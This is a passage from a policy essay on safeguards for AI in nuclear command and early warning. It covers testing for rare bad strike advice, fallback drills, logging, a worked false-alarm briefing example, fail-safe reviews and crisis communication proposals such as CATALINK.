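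Long's paper also shows how a reference aid could gradually become an adviser. American presidents already have the "Black Book", a binder of material for urgent nuclear decisions. Staff could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases. Later versions could offer information that the president seemed to be looking for, and eventually recommend courses of action. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but would probably add risk.

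A rule has to specify which step it forbids. The federation proposes requiring a new review, new tests and new authorisation before a support tool is used for a more sensitive function.

### Tests, fallbacks and records

Testers need many runs to find rare bad advice. If a model recommends a nuclear strike in 1 per cent of its answers to a prompt, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Combining ten wordings, nine states and three deadlines gives 270 prompts, or 81,000 runs at 300 per prompt. That is practical for software, since Jensen and colleagues' benchmark used more than four times as many runs.

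The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends testing the whole team of people and AI, including when operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. People cannot repeat an exercise thousands of times, so testers could use software runs to find rare bad recommendations, then plant them in exercises to see whether staff catch them. Shanahan wants a review of AI risks to include conventional sensors and intelligence systems outside nuclear command, because their errors can also reach a leader.

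A fallback works only if staff practise with it. At an earlier meeting of the Federation of American Scientists, participants warned that people who relied on AI could lose skills and panic if it failed. Regular shifts without AI would help prevent both. They would also make it easier for commanders to switch off a suspect tool, which they might otherwise keep using for lack of an alternative.

A useful log would record the model's version, the data and instructions it received, its output and what each person saw. Investigators of NORAD's 1979 alarm could not reproduce the exact failure, and a language model's failures would be even harder to investigate without such records because it can give different answers to the same question. Hays suggests letting qualified staff flag or correct AI outputs and keeping every version, as Wikipedia does. If AI-generated text also stayed labeled as such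 when staff reused it, a leader's advisers could trace a claim to its source.

### One alarm, two briefings

Suppose that during a crisis a satellite reports three missiles rising from a rival's territory. A second satellite covers the same area but detects nothing, and ground radars cannot see the missiles until minute 11. Each satellite detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm on any day. At minute 9, the president could hear a one-line verdict:

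> Three missiles inbound, 91 per cent confidence. Recommend a limited strike on the launch sites.

Or the president could hear a redesigned brief, timed here at 150 words a minute:

| Part | What the president hears | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One satellite reports three missiles. A second covers the area and reports nothing. Radar could detect them from minute 11. | 8 |
| Software | The software's verdict is unknown. | 2 |
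| Probability | Staff put the chance of an attack between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Radar confirmation would raise that to about 50 per cent or more. | 12 |
| Past errors | This satellite has raised three such alarms in eight years. All were false. | 5 |
| For and against | The heat pattern matches a missile. But a disarming strike would need far more than three. | 6 |
| Options | You can wait for radar, call the other government, move to safety or order a strike. Waiting until minute 11 closes none of these. | 10 |
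| Dissent | The dissenter warns that three missiles could come first, to blind our radars. | 5 |

Both briefs use the same sensor data. The first satellite's alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, and the second satellite's silence divides them by about 100, so together they raise the odds about tenfold. The software that produced the one-line verdict was trained on equal numbers of attacks and false alarms, which built in a base rate of 50 per cent. A tenfold increase turns those even odds into ten to one, a 91 per cent probability of attack. The staff in the redesigned brief started from a base rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, so the same evidence gives them a probability of between 0.1 and 1 per cent.

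The redesigned brief also shows the president that the satellite readings conflict, which the first verdict leaves out. The developers set its software to report "unknown" when sensors conflict, as they do here. Because the other advisers lean towards a false alarm, the dissenter argues that the attack could be real.

The redesigned brief takes 48 seconds, compared with 6 for the verdict. The extra 42 seconds are a tenth of the seven minutes that Blair's timetable leaves for a decision. The brief would fit into the minute that Blair allows for briefing only if the briefer left out the details of the strike options until the president asked for them. Questions would take more time. If the radars confirmed the missiles at minute 11, the president would still have six minutes to order a launch before the deadline at minute 17.

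No one has tested whether a president would decide better with the second brief. Experiments on strike menus and machine advice support parts of the design, but most participants were members of the public. A frightened president might also fixate on the highest figure or stop listening before the options are presented.

Researchers could randomly assign former officials and officers to one of the two briefs in a timed simulation. The simulation would need to include real attacks as well as false alarms, because if every alarm were false, a brief that made everyone wait would look perfect.

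### What institutions propose and what governments have adopted

The United States has partly adopted some of these principles through NORAD's separate test site and the two-sensor rule. It has also carried out a fail-safe review, one of the main institutional proposals.

A fail-safe review examines a state's nuclear weapons and related systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, published by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), lists typical safeguards, including coded locks on weapons and a rule that nobody can launch or detonate a weapon alone. NTI worked with Congress to require a new American review.

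The defence act for fiscal year 2022 ordered an independent advisory committee to carry out the review. NTI's fact sheet lists mistaken nuclear use after a false warning among the dangers the review was meant to address. The review ended in 2024, and Congress received a briefing. NTI has since held workshops for Chinese, French, British, Indian and Pakistani specialists and officials to encourage similar reviews in other countries.

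The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls on governments to cover AI in their fail-safe reviews. It warns that some assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold, such as the assumptions that systems behave largely as designed and that testing can establish whether they work. There is not yet a completed AI review by which to judge the proposal.

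The Federation of American Scientists' risk-assessment framework is also only a proposal. Under it, Strategic Command, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the agency responsible for nuclear warheads and two Pentagon policy offices would write common rules for assessing AI. The assessments would cover false statements by models, people's reliance on the models, and simulated attacks on the software. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would then apply the rules.

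This would let people who understand nuclear operations run the tests, but Strategic Command would be helping to judge tools it wants to use. An outside committee like the one for the fail-safe review could reduce that conflict of interest. The federation's 2025 meeting also recommended comparing AI with other ways to achieve the same benefit, such as changes in doctrine.

These proposals use "firebreak" in two senses. The federation means a rule that stops a support tool from drifting into a riskier role. Kimball means an automated block inside a command system that prevents AI from starting or escalating nuclear use without human approval.

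The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The partners plan to list specific safeguards, try them in American tabletop exercises and then ask experts whether they would suit other nuclear states. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, also wants governments to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and accept independent audits. The nuclear-armed states have not agreed to any of this.

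The Institute for Security and Technology works on AI safeguards and communication between leaders. *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), its study for the US State Department, covers technical safety measures and steps that states could take to build confidence in each other. The institute has also proposed CATALINK, a last-resort messaging system for leaders whose ordinary hotlines have failed.

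Under CATALINK, leaders would carry a simple device called the PUCK, which would send messages through a mesh network. Such a network can pass messages along many routes, so it could keep working if the internet, mobile networks or undersea cables failed. The Institute for Security and Technology wants the system to use open-source technology and as few components as possible, so that users can inspect the design. CATALINK would supplement existing hotlines and could connect several leaders at once, which the institute says no established system can do.

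The idea came out of meetings at Stanford in 2019, and the Swiss and German foreign ministries have funded work on it. In December 2025 the idea was still a blueprint. The institute held a workshop in Geneva in February 2026. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* recommends involving engineers from Russia and China to build trust.

A secure link would be more useful for sharing information that the president's staff could check, such as the time and path of a research rocket, than for relaying denials. It would not show whether the person at the other end was telling the truth. In the invented alarm, the rival's leader would probably deny an attack whether or not one was under way, so a denial alone would barely change the odds of an attack. The link would also let a government warn others that it had launched a missile by accident.

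The United States is adopting military AI faster than it is adopting these safeguards. The head of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission, Kimball reports. In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to speed up its use of advanced AI while keeping it controllable and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). The order gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

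### Deterrence, secrecy and rivals

More caution could weaken deterrence if an opponent expected a president to hesitate until the silos were destroyed. Most of the ten principles avoid this problem because their burdens fall in peacetime. The redesigned brief takes up time in a crisis, but it leaves every option open until the same deadline. Waiting for a late radar report is riskier, since a real attack could destroy the silo missiles and leave retaliation mainly to submarines. Barring automatic launch also means giving up any bargaining advantage of the kind Schwartz and Horowitz tested.

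The objection is stronger for states with fewer secure weapons or closer enemies. A 48-second brief would be useless to a Pakistani officer with less time than that to identify an incoming missile. Such a state would have to decide in advance what its forces do when the evidence is unclear, and waiting would be a safer default than launching.

Too much caution could also delay useful technology. Long argues that the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with the existing semi-automated system's, although he gives no figures. If he is right, a ban or a very slow approval process would keep a worse tool in use. The Pentagon could test his claim by running new software beside the current system for years without showing its output to warning crews. The trial would let it compare false alarms, but not how well either system detects a real nuclear attack.

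Secrecy is harder to overcome, because published test results could show an opponent how to fool a warning tool. But secrecy also lets agencies hide poor results, and Hays considers excessive secrecy and proprietary software major barriers to accountability. Governments could publish the test methods and pass marks while giving the results only to cleared outside reviewers and legislators. Congress can require an independent examination of secret systems, as it did with the fail-safe review. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, and researchers without clearance could test only substitutes for the real tools.

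Rivals may also refuse to adopt the same limits. Su and colleagues warn that fear of being left behind could push a state to use more AI in its nuclear systems. But a state that prevents its own false alarms is safer even if its rivals do nothing, and NTI points out that fail-safe reviews need no negotiation. Reciprocity matters more for crisis links, which both sides must take part in, and for promises not to automate retaliation, which outsiders would struggle to verify.

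Leaders may be a bigger obstacle to these principles than rivals are. Torges argues that commanders have good reason to accept safeguards that protect their control from hackers or faulty systems, but often resist checks on their own orders. This suggests that independent channels and separate test data will be easier to introduce than a dissenter who can challenge a recommendation in front of the president. Congress required the fail-safe review instead of waiting for the Pentagon to volunteer, and it could try to require the principles that leaders are likely to resist.
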